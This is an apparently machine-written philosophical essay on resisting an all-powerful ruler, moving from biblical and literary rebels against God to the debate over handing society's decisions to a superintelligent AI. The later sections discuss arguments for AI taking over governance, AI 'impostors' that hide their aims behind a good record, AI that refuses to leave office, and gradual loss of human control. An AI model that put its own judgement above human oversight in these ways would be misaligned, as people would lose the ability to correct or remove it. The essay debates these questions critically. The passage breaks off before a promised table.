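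Unseen observers pose a harder problem for acting freely, since they might reward people who comply and punish those who don't. But someone who considers what the simulators probably want and decides to do it is still acting on their own judgement. That person would have to abandon their judgement only if the simulators rewarded unthinking obedience.

Suppose she values a life of her own at 90 and a life spent trying to please the simulators at 50, and they might add a reward of 1,000 for one or the other. Trying to please them is the better bet only if she thinks the chance that they reward it is more than 4 percentage points (40/1,000) higher than the chance that they reward independence. She has no evidence for such a gap, and simulators who wanted entertainment might well prefer a rebel.

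As the reward grows, the gap she needs shrinks, and for an endless reward any gap would be enough. The slightest hunch about what the simulators liked would then outweigh everything else she cared about, and anyone who could give her such a hunch could control her life.

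## When is it right to resist, and how?

Someone living under a far stronger ruler can resist without trying to overthrow it, by arguing, protesting, refusing to do or say what it wants, or breaking its rules. The Bible and later literature contain famous cases of each, with God as the ruler.

Most rebels in these cases accuse God of doing something wrong, such as letting innocent people die. They would have the same complaint against an equal who did it, so their cases can't show whether having power over people wrongs them even if the ruler does nothing else wrong. We need a case in which the rebel objects only to the ruler's power.

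### Arguing and protesting

In Genesis, God considers hiding his plan for Sodom from Abraham, then decides to tell him. Abraham asks whether God will really destroy the righteous along with the wicked: "Shall not the Judge of all the earth do right?" The question assumes, as Leibniz later did, that justice means the same for God as for a human judge. Abraham calls himself dust and ashes but keeps bargaining. He also asks for more than strict justice requires. God could protect the innocent by getting them out, as he later does with Lot, but Abraham wants the whole city spared for their sake.

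An all-knowing God can't learn anything from Abraham's argument over Sodom, so the argument must have had some other use. Just before it, God says he has chosen Abraham to teach his household justice, and perhaps letting Abraham plead was part of his own education. A superintelligence would not know everything, so arguing with it might also improve its decisions.

Job goes further and accuses God of wronging him. God has let Satan take Job's animals, his ten children and his health, to find out whether Job is good only because he is rewarded for it. Job's friends tell him that he must have sinned. He insists that he hasn't, and demands to see the charges in writing. God answers out of a whirlwind, asking where Job was when God laid the foundations of the earth. Job withdraws his complaint, but God then rebukes the friends, who had defended God by accusing Job falsely, for not speaking the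 truth about him as Job has.

Job never disobeys God, and he refuses his wife's advice to curse God and die. But God's reply to Job's complaints is about how much Job doesn't know, and God never mentions the test. Job later has ten more children, but that doesn't help the ten who died during the test.

### Refusing

Abraham pleaded with God to spare Sodom, but he does not argue when God tells him to sacrifice his son Isaac. He sets out early the next morning, and an angel stops him only when he has the knife in his hand.

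In *Fear and Trembling* (1843), the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, writing under a pseudonym, compares Abraham with Agamemnon, who sacrifices his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail. Agamemnon puts his duty as a king above his duty as a father, and everyone can understand his reason and weep with him. Abraham has no public purpose and can't explain himself to anyone. The narrator says that Abraham is great only if a person's duty to God can come before ethics, and that otherwise he is a murderer. Abraham also goes beyond resignation, because he trusts that he will get his son Isaac back in this life. The narrator admires this trust without claiming to understand it, and he worries about a man who hears a sermon on Abraham and goes home to sacrifice his own son.

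In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), Kant suggests that Abraham should have refused the command to sacrifice Isaac, answering that he was certain he ought not to kill his good son but not certain that the voice he heard was God's. Kant denies that God would give such an order, so he isn't advising anyone to defy God. Quinn's worshipper reasoned the same way when she was surer that an act was wrong than that God had commanded it.

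Abraham's defenders can say that his evidence was unusually good. He had dealt with God for decades and had a son at a hundred, as God had promised. If he was surer of the voice than of his conscience, he might have been right to obey. But nobody else could have checked his evidence, so his neighbours would still have been right to take away the knife.

The theologian Henry Mansel argued that God's goodness may differ in kind from human goodness, so we can't judge God by our own standards. Mill replied in his 1865 book on the philosopher William Hamilton (discussed in Ryan 1979, *Mill on Hamilton's Philosophy*) that if someone convinced him such a being ruled the world, he would bear his fate as best he could. But he would not call it good unless it was good in the sense in which he used the word of people, and if it could send him to hell for that, "to hell I will go". *Mr. Mill on Sir W.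 Hamilton* (2016), a Victorian review reprinted online, quotes this passage, the most famous in the book.

Mill promises only to withhold praise, which is less than this last phrase suggests, because praising a ruler he thought unjust would be a lie. He doesn't say that he would disobey the being's other orders or try to overthrow it. An all-powerful ruler could force him to say the words, but he wouldn't mean them unless it also changed his mind about justice.

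Christopher Coope thinks Mansel was partly right. In *Good-bye to the problem of evil, hello to the problem of veracity* (2001), he argues that what makes a thing good depends on what kind of thing it is. Sharpness makes a knife good, for example, but not a pillow. What makes a man good would therefore not be what makes God good. Mill could accept this and still refuse to worship, because if God can be a good God without being just or honest, his goodness gives people no reason to trust him.

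Before Ivan Karamazov tells Alyosha about the Grand Inquisitor, he describes a general who had his hounds tear an eight-year-old serf boy to pieces in front of the boy's mother, because the boy had hurt a dog's paw. Ivan grants that God exists, and that at the end of time everyone may see why such things had to happen, and the mother may embrace the general. But he refuses to be part of that reconciliation, and will "most respectfully return Him the ticket". He says the mother may forgive the general for her own suffering, but she has no right to forgive him for her son's.

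Ivan can therefore accept that the final good will far outweigh the harm. He objects to the boy being made to suffer for it. He asks Alyosha whether he would torture one small child to make everyone happy forever, and Alyosha says he would not. Many theists would answer that God lets a child suffer only if the child also benefits in the end. This weakens Ivan's objection, but the boy still never agreed to suffer.

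The French writer Albert Camus saw a danger in Ivan's position. In a chapter that Scraps from the Loft reprinted as *Ivan Karamazov and the Rebellion against God*, he observes that Ivan would refuse immortality even if it existed, but that Ivan then reasons as though it did not. Ivan concludes that without immortality there is no virtue, and he lets his father's murder go ahead. His original protest required neither, since a man who returns his ticket because a child suffered has every reason to go on believing that cruelty is wrong.

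### Disobeying and overthrowing

In the Bible's first act of disobedience, Adam and Eve eat the fruit of the tree of knowledge. Christians have usually regarded this as the origin of human sin, but the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin, in *God and the State*, calls Satan "the first freethinker" for suggesting it. Bakunin argues that God wanted people to remain ignorant animals and that Satan set them free. If God made the rule to keep people ignorant, Adam and Eve had as good a reason to break it as Frederick Douglass had to keep learning to read after his master forbade it. But God had let them eat from every other tree, and a believer can see the one prohibition as a chance to show trust. Eve also had only the serpent's word that God had lied about the fruit.

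Bakunin wrote *God and the State* in 1871, and it was published in 1882, after his death. His case for getting rid of God applies whatever God has done. He argued that a master "remains none the less always a master", however liberal he wants to be, so God could serve human liberty only by ceasing to exist. Bakunin reversed Voltaire's remark that if God did not exist, it would be necessary to invent him, and said that if God did exist, it would be necessary to abolish him.

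In *The Rebel* (1951), Camus describes how a particular grievance might lead someone to a demand like this. A slave who has taken orders all his life suddenly refuses one. He has often obeyed worse orders, but this time he feels that his master has gone too far, which means he believes there is a limit and that something in him is worth defending. He then rejects everything he put up with before, and finally slavery itself. Camus thinks the slave is defending something he shares with everyone, even his master.

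Camus's metaphysical rebellion is the same protest directed at the human condition, above all at death and undeserved suffering. The metaphysical rebel begins as a blasphemer rather than an atheist, because he needs someone to accuse. Camus admired him but feared what he might become. The slave "starts by begging for justice and ends by wanting to wear a crown", and people who have dethroned God may kill to create the justice they wanted from him. Camus therefore set a limit. Rebellion appeals to what people have in common, so rebels who destroy this become accomplices to murder. He also did not expect rebellion to end all injustice. In the closing pages, which The Marginalian (2016) quotes, he says that children will still die unjustly even in a perfect society.

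Camus is less convincing when he says that God's power, like the master's, depends on people's submission. A human master needs his slaves' work and is vulnerable to them when he sleeps. An all-powerful God needs nothing from us, and a superintelligence that ran its own machines might need nothing from us either.

### When the ruler has done nothing wrong

Of these rebels, only Bakunin would clearly object to a ruler with a perfect record. He also offers a proof that there is no God. If God existed, people would be slaves, but they "can and must be free", so God does not exist. The proof works only if people in fact have no master, which a believer denies. If Bakunin means only that people *ought* to be free, God's existence would be bad but still possible.

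Bakunin's other argument is that obedience is slavery only when the master is outside us. He says that we are completely subject to the laws of nature, but that this does not humiliate us because these laws are part of what we are. For him, liberty means obeying them because we have recognised them for ourselves, not because someone else has imposed them. John Paul II similarly thought that human reason could recognise God's law as its own. They disagree about whether God is an external master, and Bakunin gives little argument for his claim that God must be one.

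The strongest support for Bakunin comes from human cases. Most people think that a slave may run away from a master who has never mistreated him and will miss him badly. If so, the slave can object to the master's power alone. But the master is still doing something to the slave by choosing not to free him.

The gentle giant in Kramer's story, by contrast, was born with her strength and can't get rid of it. Even if the villagers are at her mercy, hardly anyone would say it is right for them to attack her in her sleep. Having power over others therefore seems to be wrong only if you took the power or could reasonably give it up.

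Theists generally think God cannot stop being all-powerful, which makes God more like the giant than the slaveholder. But God could promise to leave people's basic liberties alone, and people might complain that God has not done so. This is a reason to ask for the promise, as Abraham might have, but a poor reason to revolt.

A superintelligence could probably hand back some of its power or let people set limits on it. If it refused, people would have a complaint even if it had never harmed anyone. It might answer that they would suffer without its protection. Slaveholders often said this about the people they enslaved, but it could be true of a superintelligence. If it were, the superintelligence would be right to keep only as much power as that protection required.

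### Resistance without hope

Philosophers usually allow force against a wrongdoer only if the wrong is serious, no milder means are available, the harm done is in proportion to the harm prevented, and there is a reasonable chance of success. Most people agree that you may kill in self-defence if you have to, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) points out that it is surprisingly difficult to explain why, or to say where the limits are.

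These conditions hardly apply to the milder forms of resistance. Nobody needs a serious grievance to ask God a question, and Ivan hurts no one by returning his ticket. A rebel cannot hurt God, so the question of proportion in a revolt against God is how much it would hurt other people. That question would be urgent in a revolt against a superintelligence that supplied everyone's food.

Nobody can defeat an all-powerful being, so the last condition always rules out revolt against God. A revolt against a superintelligence might have some chance of success. Suppose it would kill 1,000 people and, if it worked, save 100,000. Counting only lives, it would need more than a 1% chance of success to be worth attempting. Resistance without force meets the condition more easily. God accepted Abraham's opening offer of fifty and then lowered the number five times at his request, and the rabbis in the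 story of the oven won by appealing to God's own law.

However, the success condition has the disturbing consequence that the stronger and more ruthless the attacker, the less his victim may do to resist him. Blake Hereth's *Honorable Survivors* (2022) discusses a case of Helen Frowe's in which Eric is raping Fran. She can't stop him, but she fights back and breaks his wrist. Almost everyone thinks that she may do this. In a case described by Husak (2018), the victim can do no more than scratch the attacker's arm, and both know that this can only make things worse for the victim.

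Daniel Statman's solution is that Fran does succeed in defending her honour. *futile resistance* explains that, for Statman, an attacker who treats his victim as a mere object also attacks her standing as a person. She can repel this second attack by resisting, even if she can do nothing about the first.

*Honorable Survivors* reports Joseph Bowen's objection that Statman's view would permit too much. A man who broke someone's wrist over an insult might also say that he was defending his honour. Hereth worries instead that the argument implies that victims of sexual assault lose their honour, when nobody should think less of them. *Feminism, Honor and Self-Defense* rejects this criticism. Statman's view seems to avoid it if the attacker only *tries* to degrade his victim, since she can resist an attempt that would have failed anyway. But it is then less clear what her resistance protects.

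In *What Is Self-Defense?*, Steinhoff (2014) avoids the problem by denying that self-defence has to aim at preventing harm. An act can count if it effectively resists an attack, or if it belongs to a type that usually does. No blow could hinder God, so a man who shook his fist at a cruel God could defend himself only in the second way, like someone punching an attacker in armour. Steinhoff's definition also requires an attack, so resisting a ruler that has never attacked its subjects wouldn't count as self-defence. Statman's argument doesn't help much either, because a kind ruler doesn't treat its subjects as mere objects.

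Self-respect may be more useful than honour in that case. In "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973), Thomas Hill describes a wife devoted to serving her husband. She wears what he likes, lives where he wants, and counts her own wishes as less important than his. She is happy, and he may be kind. Hill thinks something is wrong if she defers because she doesn't understand that she has equal rights, or thinks they hardly matter. If she fully understood her rights and still chose to put her husband first, she would not be servile. The same could be true of a believer who submits to God in the way Mark Murphy describes.

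Bernard Boxill adds a reason to object out loud. In "Self-Respect and Protest" (1976), he considers people who keep quiet about injustice, or pretend to accept it, because speaking up is dangerous and would change nothing. Someone who pretends for long enough may begin to wonder whether he is still pretending. Protesting gives him evidence that he still believes in his own rights, even if his oppressor takes no notice. This would hold even under a God or superintelligence that could read his mind, because he might still be unsure what he believed.

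Self-respect does not require anyone to fight. Fran may have done best to keep still, and she would have had nothing to be ashamed of. Self-respect also cannot justify harming bystanders, who have done nothing to lower anyone's standing. It is a much stronger reason for argument, protest or refusal than for a hopeless revolt.

### The case for submitting

The English Catholic philosopher Peter Geach thought that asking why we should obey God was insane. In *The Moral Law and the Law of God*, Geach (1969) starts from the view that any rational answer to "Why shouldn't I?" must mention something the questioner wants and can't get if he goes ahead. He also holds that everything good or bad that happens to anyone comes through God's providence, so nobody can gain by defying God. He compares a rebel to a businessman trying to cheat someone who holds the mortgage on his whole business and knows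 exactly what the businessman is doing.

Critics would call this power-worship, and Geach agrees. But he thinks worshipping the supreme power frees people from cringing before any other. A dictator can threaten a believer, but nothing can happen to her unless God allows it, so she has no reason to fear the dictator. This lack of fear helps to explain why devout people have often been brave dissidents.

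Geach's argument leaves out goods that consist in the refusal itself. Mill wanted to avoid calling injustice good, and he succeeded as soon as he refused, whatever happened to him afterwards. Geach might correctly answer that God could have stopped Mill mid-sentence, but a God who let him finish would have given him what he wanted. Geach also holds that God forbids lying, and that we know lying is bad before we know anything about God's commands. His God would therefore never ask Mill to praise what Mill thought was unjust.

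The argument does not apply to a superintelligence. Geach says it made sense for Prometheus to defy Zeus, because Zeus had not made him and had only limited power over him. Likewise, a superintelligence that people had built would not have made them and would have only limited power over them.

Sceptical theists offer a less frightening reason to submit. They hold that if God has good reasons for allowing suffering, we should not expect to see them. A beginner who can't think why a chess champion gave up her queen would be foolish to conclude that the move was a blunder. The philosopher Stephen Wykstra compares our understanding of God's purposes to a baby's understanding of its parents' purposes. On this view, Job and Ivan are in no position to say that God has done wrong.

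The usual objection is that this would paralyse us. If a drowning child's death might serve some good that we can't imagine, it is not obvious that we should save the child. Sceptical theists reply that we have to act on the reasons we can see, and we can see good reasons to save the child. That seems right, but acting on the reasons we can see would also justify Abraham in refusing God's command to kill Isaac.

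Many believers would say that they submit out of trust in God, without calculation. In the 1950s, Basil Mitchell told a story about a partisan in an occupied country. One night the partisan meets a stranger who says he leads the resistance and asks the partisan to trust him whatever happens. The partisan is deeply impressed. Afterwards he sometimes sees the stranger helping his friends and sometimes sees him in police uniform, handing them over, but he keeps saying that the stranger is on their side.

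Mitchell's partisan has some reason to keep trusting the stranger, since we all owe people we know well some loyalty when the evidence turns against them. He admits that the evidence counts against the stranger, and it troubles him. Someone can trust God in this way and still complain, as Job did. But the partisan has met the stranger only once, and a police spy would have asked for the same trust.

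### Telling a perfect ruler from an impostor

Miracles would not settle whether to obey, because they show only power. In Deuteronomy, Moses warns the Israelites not to listen to prophets who tell them to follow other gods, even if the prophets' signs come true.

Whether the ruler lies is a better test. Geach thinks a revelation from a god who might lie would be worthless, since the revelation itself might be a lie. He mentions that the Greek poet Xenophanes rejected the traditional gods because the stories made them liars and cheats. Kant proposes a similar test, based on wicked commands instead of lies. Both tests can expose an impostor but can't prove a ruler is genuine, since a clever impostor would tell the truth and give good orders for as long as it needed to.

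How much a good record shows depends on how often an impostor would slip. Suppose that you begin by thinking it equally likely that the ruler is perfect or an impostor, and that it then behaves perfectly. Your confidence that it is perfect should be:

| An impostor's chance of slipping each year | After 10 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 53% | 73% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

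Ten years of good behaviour is fairly good evidence that you aren't dealing with a careless impostor, and a century is almost conclusive, but no amount is evidence against an impostor that never slips. A human fraud would probably be careless, while a superintelligence could be one that almost never slips.

Sceptical theism makes the problem worse. If God may have reasons beyond our understanding for allowing a massacre, God may also have such reasons for deceiving us. Neither lying nor cruelty would then expose an impostor, because it could always say that its reasons were beyond us. People who want to be able to catch an impostor have to treat some acts as too wicked for a perfect ruler, whatever explanation it offers. They may then reject a perfect ruler by mistake, but without such a limit they could never reject any ruler.

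Bakunin advised consulting several experts and comparing their opinions. He thought a society that gave special powers to geniuses would often mistake a charlatan for a genius, and might turn a real genius into a charlatan. Comparison is harder when there is only one God or one superintelligence, though Eve could have asked God about the serpent's claim before she ate the fruit.

A person who can't tell which kind of ruler she has can still ask it for reasons, protest when they seem bad, and refuse to do what looks plainly wicked. This would help protect her from an impostor. Under a perfect ruler, she might lose something by refusing an important request, but the ruler would understand why she hesitated. Moses forbids the Israelites to put God to the test, but he is speaking to people whom God, by his account, had already brought out of Egypt. Most people deciding whether to trust a voice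 have much less evidence.

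## Should people hand decisions to a superintelligent AI?

People cannot decide whether God exists, but they can still decide whether to build a superintelligence. They have roughly four options. They could hand their main decisions over to it, keep making those decisions themselves with the AI as an adviser, hold AI back so that it never gets too far ahead of the people in charge of it, or refuse to build it. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several AI companies debated this in public, and none argued for handing decisions over to AI.

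### What the companies said

Early in the dispute, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that if curing cancer means people lose all control and voice in the future, that is "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November, according to The Straits Times, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Three days later, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with Dario Amodei agreed that people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed the claim, saying that Amodei had always supported human supervision and that the company trains its AI, Claude, to preserve human control.

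Amodei answered the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit reprints. He wrote that people have defended autocracy since Greek and Roman times by claiming that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts that claim, but thinks that even if it were true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He says this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

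Much of the usual case against autocrats is that they are selfish or foolish, which a superintelligence might not be. Amodei used only the part of that case that also applies to a good ruler, which is close to Estlund's point that knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule. But Amodei did not say what should happen if voters chose, through a legitimate democratic process, to be ruled by AI.

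Some of his earlier remarks are hard to reconcile with the post. In February, according to The Straits Times, he told The New York Times that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. This is consistent with the post if he meant something like braking a car, because the post distinguishes automating such tasks from governing. In late 2024, however, he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would give orders to humans and to other AIs. Predicting this doesn't mean he wanted it, but leading people goes beyond the kind of task automation that the post separates from governing.

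Critics also point to an old internal slide by Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan that mentions a "utopia ruled by god in a box". *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* asks Amodei whether he disavows it. The phrase appears in brackets and could have been a joke, so it is weak evidence of a plan.

Everyone in this dispute had a commercial interest in it. Anthropic had gone public a week earlier, and Altman and Wang run competing businesses. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic's competitors also worried in private that talk of ceding control was increasing political opposition. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they repeat slogans about human control while selling products that automate as much as his do. Yet his own company told investors that each version of Claude speeds up the development of the next, a process that he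 says may need limits. A company can easily promise to keep people in charge as long as the promise doesn't delay a product.

### The best case for a handover

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog defends handing decisions to AI, the option that the executives disowned. The blogger argues that engineers can aim directly for goodness, whereas evolution did not select people for goodness itself. A machine could therefore be much kinder and fairer than anyone alive. It would also understand more and decide faster, which could be vital if new technology let small groups threaten whole civilisations.

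The main support for the argument comes from history. Nearly every past society oppressed people because of their race, sex or religion, fought unnecessary wars or routinely tortured prisoners. Ours is unlikely to be the first to make no mistakes on that scale. Good advice might not be enough to correct such mistakes, since many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. A wise adviser would probably have had little success persuading eighteenth-century planters to free their slaves.

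Bentham's Bulldog worries especially about digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers. If such beings are possible, they might one day vastly outnumber humans, and humans who kept all the power could treat nearly everyone badly. Refusing a handover would then disenfranchise far more beings than agreeing to one. The blogger therefore prefers to hand over power by giving AIs political rights and letting them become the majority. People might keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of space.

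The proposal to hand over decisions applies to future AIs, not today's. Before any handover, people would need strong evidence that the AIs had no hidden aims. The AIs would have to be good at moral philosophy and willing to revise their values for good reasons. They would also need a record of making good decisions in lower-stakes roles, such as running a company. After that, humans would make the major decisions in consultation with them for a period before handing over control.

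The point about digital minds is the hardest to answer, because it turns the democratic objection to handover into an argument for it. But people could avoid mistreating those minds by not creating them, and this would not deprive any existing being of a vote. Giving votes to minds that can copy themselves or be copied would also let whoever owns the most computers create a majority. Bentham's Bulldog would tightly restrict who may create new AIs, which would help, but whoever enforced the restriction would control which new voters are created.

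A different weakness in the argument from history is that an AI could correct our moral mistakes only by disagreeing with us, and we would then have to tell whether it had made a moral discovery or was faulty. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. But the philosophers would be relying on the judgement that the AI was supposed to improve on. Viehoff raises the same difficulty about moral experts.

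The blogger Scott Alexander makes a more political case in *Against Against Handover*. He rejects "successionism", the view that AIs should replace people or override their interests, and defines a handover as serving those interests. He thinks of the state as a provider of services such as public order. He argues that we would let robots collect the rubbish if they did it better than people, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently.

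Alexander's strongest argument is that AI could make it easier for a president to become a tyrant. Would-be tyrants usually fail because workers and soldiers would refuse to cooperate, but AI may replace both. Whoever commands the machines could then seize power without anyone's consent. Even if three officials had to approve each order, those three could conspire. Alexander proposes building AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy itself and would disobey an illegal order from anybody. He accepts that this is already a kind of handover to AI.

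Republicans should take this seriously, because "human control" of AI could mean control by a handful of people. Altman wrote in September that an extraordinarily powerful AI could be "extremely dystopian" if it let one person or company impose their worldview on everyone else, according to The Free Press Journal.

Alexander then imagines an election in which one candidate is an AI that cannot lie, has no desires except to serve, and agrees with you more than its human rivals do. He asks whether you would really vote for a human instead. Perhaps you should choose the AI, if you could vote it out four years later. But if it lost and refused to leave office, the AI soldiers would have to remove it. If they came from the same company and training, they might share whatever fault had made it stay.

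### When does a task become rule?

Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is clear in simple cases. A woman whose car drives her to work has still decided where to work. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which is about AI agents that use people's online accounts for them, sets out conditions that also fit larger cases. The owner must authorise the agent explicitly for a particular task, she must be able to withdraw that authority, and she can pass on only rights she already has. If she can't withdraw it, she has come close to giving the account away. These conditions allow a city to let an AI time its traffic lights, but "govern us well" hardly counts as a particular task because it has no boundaries.

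People could still lose control through a long series of proper delegations. *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture by Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was speaking for himself, describes a company whose AI does the research, negotiates the contracts and allocates the capital. If human managers only slow the AI down, the company's owners have a strong reason to remove them, and so do the owners of every competing company. Governments then face the same pressure. People end up comfortable but with no control over where they are going, even though nobody in the story wants to disempower them and no machine rebels.

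Rost feared that legislatures would hand over one task after another because the AI was better at each. Competition makes this worse, since even someone who foresees the result may be unable to refuse. Ball says many people in the industry, including some who hate the idea, think the result is inevitable.

Ball rejects handing decisions to a superintelligent AI, partly because people made civilisation and it belongs to them. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, reached a similar conclusion from Genesis, in which God gives humanity dominion over the earth. But building something does not always entitle your descendants to run it, and Moore's argument depends on accepting the Bible. Ball's stronger argument is that a citizen does not lose her standing because her neighbour has better judgement, so she should not lose it to a cleverer machine either. This applies even if the neighbour means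 well and is right.

### Keeping AI as an adviser

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) compares AI to government agencies, which have more expertise than the legislatures that create them and may drift from the goals they were given. Administrative law deals with this through rules about when and what a legislature may delegate and which procedures the agency must follow. The comparison is useful for AI that officials can still supervise. But courts can review an agency only because judges can follow its reasons, so the comparison may not extend to a superintelligence whose reasons are too complex for them to follow.

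Bentham's Bulldog objects that letting people overrule a superintelligence would be like letting a beginner veto chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. If winning were all that mattered, the beginner should defer to Carlsen. But citizens don't agree on what their country should aim for in the way that chess players agree on what counts as winning. A beginner could also reasonably insist on a veto if Carlsen were betting the beginner's house on the game.

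An AI could instead represent each voter separately. Alexander suggests that you might train one on your political opinions and send it to negotiate with everybody else's. It would vote as you would if you were better informed and had thousands of hours to spare, and you could override it whenever you liked. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a more modest project called Brazucracia, which aims to rank the proposals most relevant to citizens whose views don't fit any one party. People have the final say in both schemes, though a voter who never checked her AI's votes would in practice be leaving the decisions to it.

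Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says no AI company has a stable alternative to handover. He thinks the alternatives he has seen would either be worse or not last, because an AI that is better and faster than its supervisors will push them aside in the way Ball describes. Keeping people in charge of a superintelligence seems to require everyone to accept worse and slower decisions indefinitely, and any company or country that stopped doing so would gain an advantage. This doesn't prove that people can't stay in charge, but "humans will stay in control" is only an aim until someone has a plan for dealing with that advantage.

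### Limiting it or leaving it unbuilt

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. OpenAI said they would be needed even if the AI were perfectly aligned, because something far beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control. This is very close to Sparrow's objection to friendly AI, which OpenAI is trying to build.

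A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards to pass each threshold. OpenAI suggests that the test for the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the model. It would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. A perplexity of ten means that the model's uncertainty about what comes next is, on average, the same as if there were ten equally likely possibilities.

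Perplexity is useful because companies can compare it, but it describes only a single model. A million copies working together might be far more powerful than one copy, though their perplexity would be the same, so OpenAI would use other tests as well. OpenAI leaves society to decide how far ahead of people AI should get.

The proposal also suits OpenAI's interests. OpenAI says it put itself at a real competitive disadvantage when it paused the training of its most capable models in September, and shared standards would hold its rivals back in similar ways. It describes AI development through a commercial "lens" as well as a national and a human one, and wants competition to continue. None of this makes the proposal bad. A sincere company would ask for the same thing, because a rule that only careful companies follow puts them at a disadvantage.

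More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition asking the US government to back an international system that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Others want to stop before building superintelligence. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) reports that a group including scientists, policymakers and actors called for a halt until someone had proved superintelligence safe and controllable. Mowshowitz argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and should ideally tell everyone else to stop too. Alexander finds handover plausible but also supports a negotiated global pause. He objects to asking careful companies to stop alone, because this could leave careless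 ones to build superintelligence.

The usual objection to a ban on superintelligence is that it would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, and that a ban might deprive us of vaccines against engineered viruses or a defence against an asteroid. These are real benefits, but it is not clear that they require a machine nobody could control, since an AI that was excellent at designing vaccines and had no other powers would not rule over anyone.

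A worldwide ban and OpenAI's cap both set a limit that nobody may cross, and both fail if one country secretly crosses it. Anyone who thinks the ban is unenforceable should therefore have the same doubts about the cap, even though the two differ in where the limit is and whether it can change.

### What the public says

Survey results vary widely with the question asked. In November 2025, Rasmussen Reports (2025) asked likely American voters under 40 about taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI control the majority of public policy decisions. Of those asked, 20% strongly supported the idea, 21% somewhat supported it and 49% opposed it. But the question opened with a reminder that many Americans are unhappy with their officials and politicians, which probably raised support. The Heartland Institute, a think tank, sponsored the survey.

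Less than a year later, about 8 in 10 American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported that, in the same month, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Adults under 50 were more worried than older adults, at 67%, although a different survey found them the most open to AI lawmakers. Few people want to stop AI completely, however. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans would rather slow it down than stop it, partly because they want to stay ahead of China.

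The Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, and 36.6% agreed. In an earlier round, reported in the project's *Democracy and AI*, 58% agreed, but that question was about local representatives. In the same report, 28% thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. Thinking that AI could make better decisions is very different from wanting it to rule, and participants in the later survey strongly preferred AI that helped them make their own informed choices.

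People also seem more willing to support a political role for AI in principle than to vote for an AI candidate. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of participants would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. But an "AI Mayor" that ran in Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, lost support from one election to the next and received only 516 votes in 2022.

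### Could people agree to it for good?

If opinion changed and 60% of voters chose a permanent handover, that would be more democratic than what is happening now. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that nobody voted to build this technology, and that companies ask the public how to adjust it but never whether it should exist. A vote would answer that objection, but it might not be enough to make the handover legitimate.

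In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that the law should refuse to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. We normally let people make their own mistakes out of respect for their liberty. But this man would use his liberty once to give up all of it, which defeats the reason for letting him choose. "It is not freedom", Mill wrote, "to be allowed to alienate his freedom." This argument doesn't depend on the master being cruel, so it applies to a friendly AI as well.

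Mill may have been too strict. People make other choices they can never undo, such as having children, and we don't consider those invalid. Some believers promise God obedience for life. But a nun who changes her mind can leave the convent, and a mother still makes the other decisions in her life. Handing over a society's main decisions would be more like a contract to become a slave if people could not revisit any of them.

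Even if a person may permanently submit to an AI's decisions, she may not make her neighbour do the same. If 60% of voters chose to hand decisions to an AI, the 40% who voted against it would be under the AI too. Losing an election is usually tolerable because the losers can try to win the next one, but this vote would abolish future elections. *Delegation Rights* argues that people can pass on only the rights they have, and no majority has a right to decide everything for everyone forever.

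Within about a century, nearly everyone living under the AI would have been born after the vote and would not have agreed to the arrangement. Locke held that a father's promises cannot bind his children, so he thought each person has to consent to a government for herself. People are also born under constitutions they did not choose, but they can amend or overthrow them.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that we already hand the future to people whose values differ from ours, and that most of us would oppose locking in our own values to prevent it. That is a good reason not to lock in our values. But a permanent handover to an AI differs from passing power to the next generation, because the people who live with the results would no longer hold the power.

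### Half a per cent a year

Small yearly risks also add up when a handover is permanent. Suppose the AI's aims have a 0.5% chance of going wrong each year, and nobody can correct them after the handover. The chance of getting through one year safely is 0.995, so the chance of getting through a century is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61%. That leaves about a 39% chance of an irreversible disaster. Over two centuries, the chance of disaster rises to about 63%.

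If people could take power back, an error would be a disaster only when they failed to notice it or failed to act. The table assumes that whenever they succeed, they repair the AI and hand over again at the same yearly risk:

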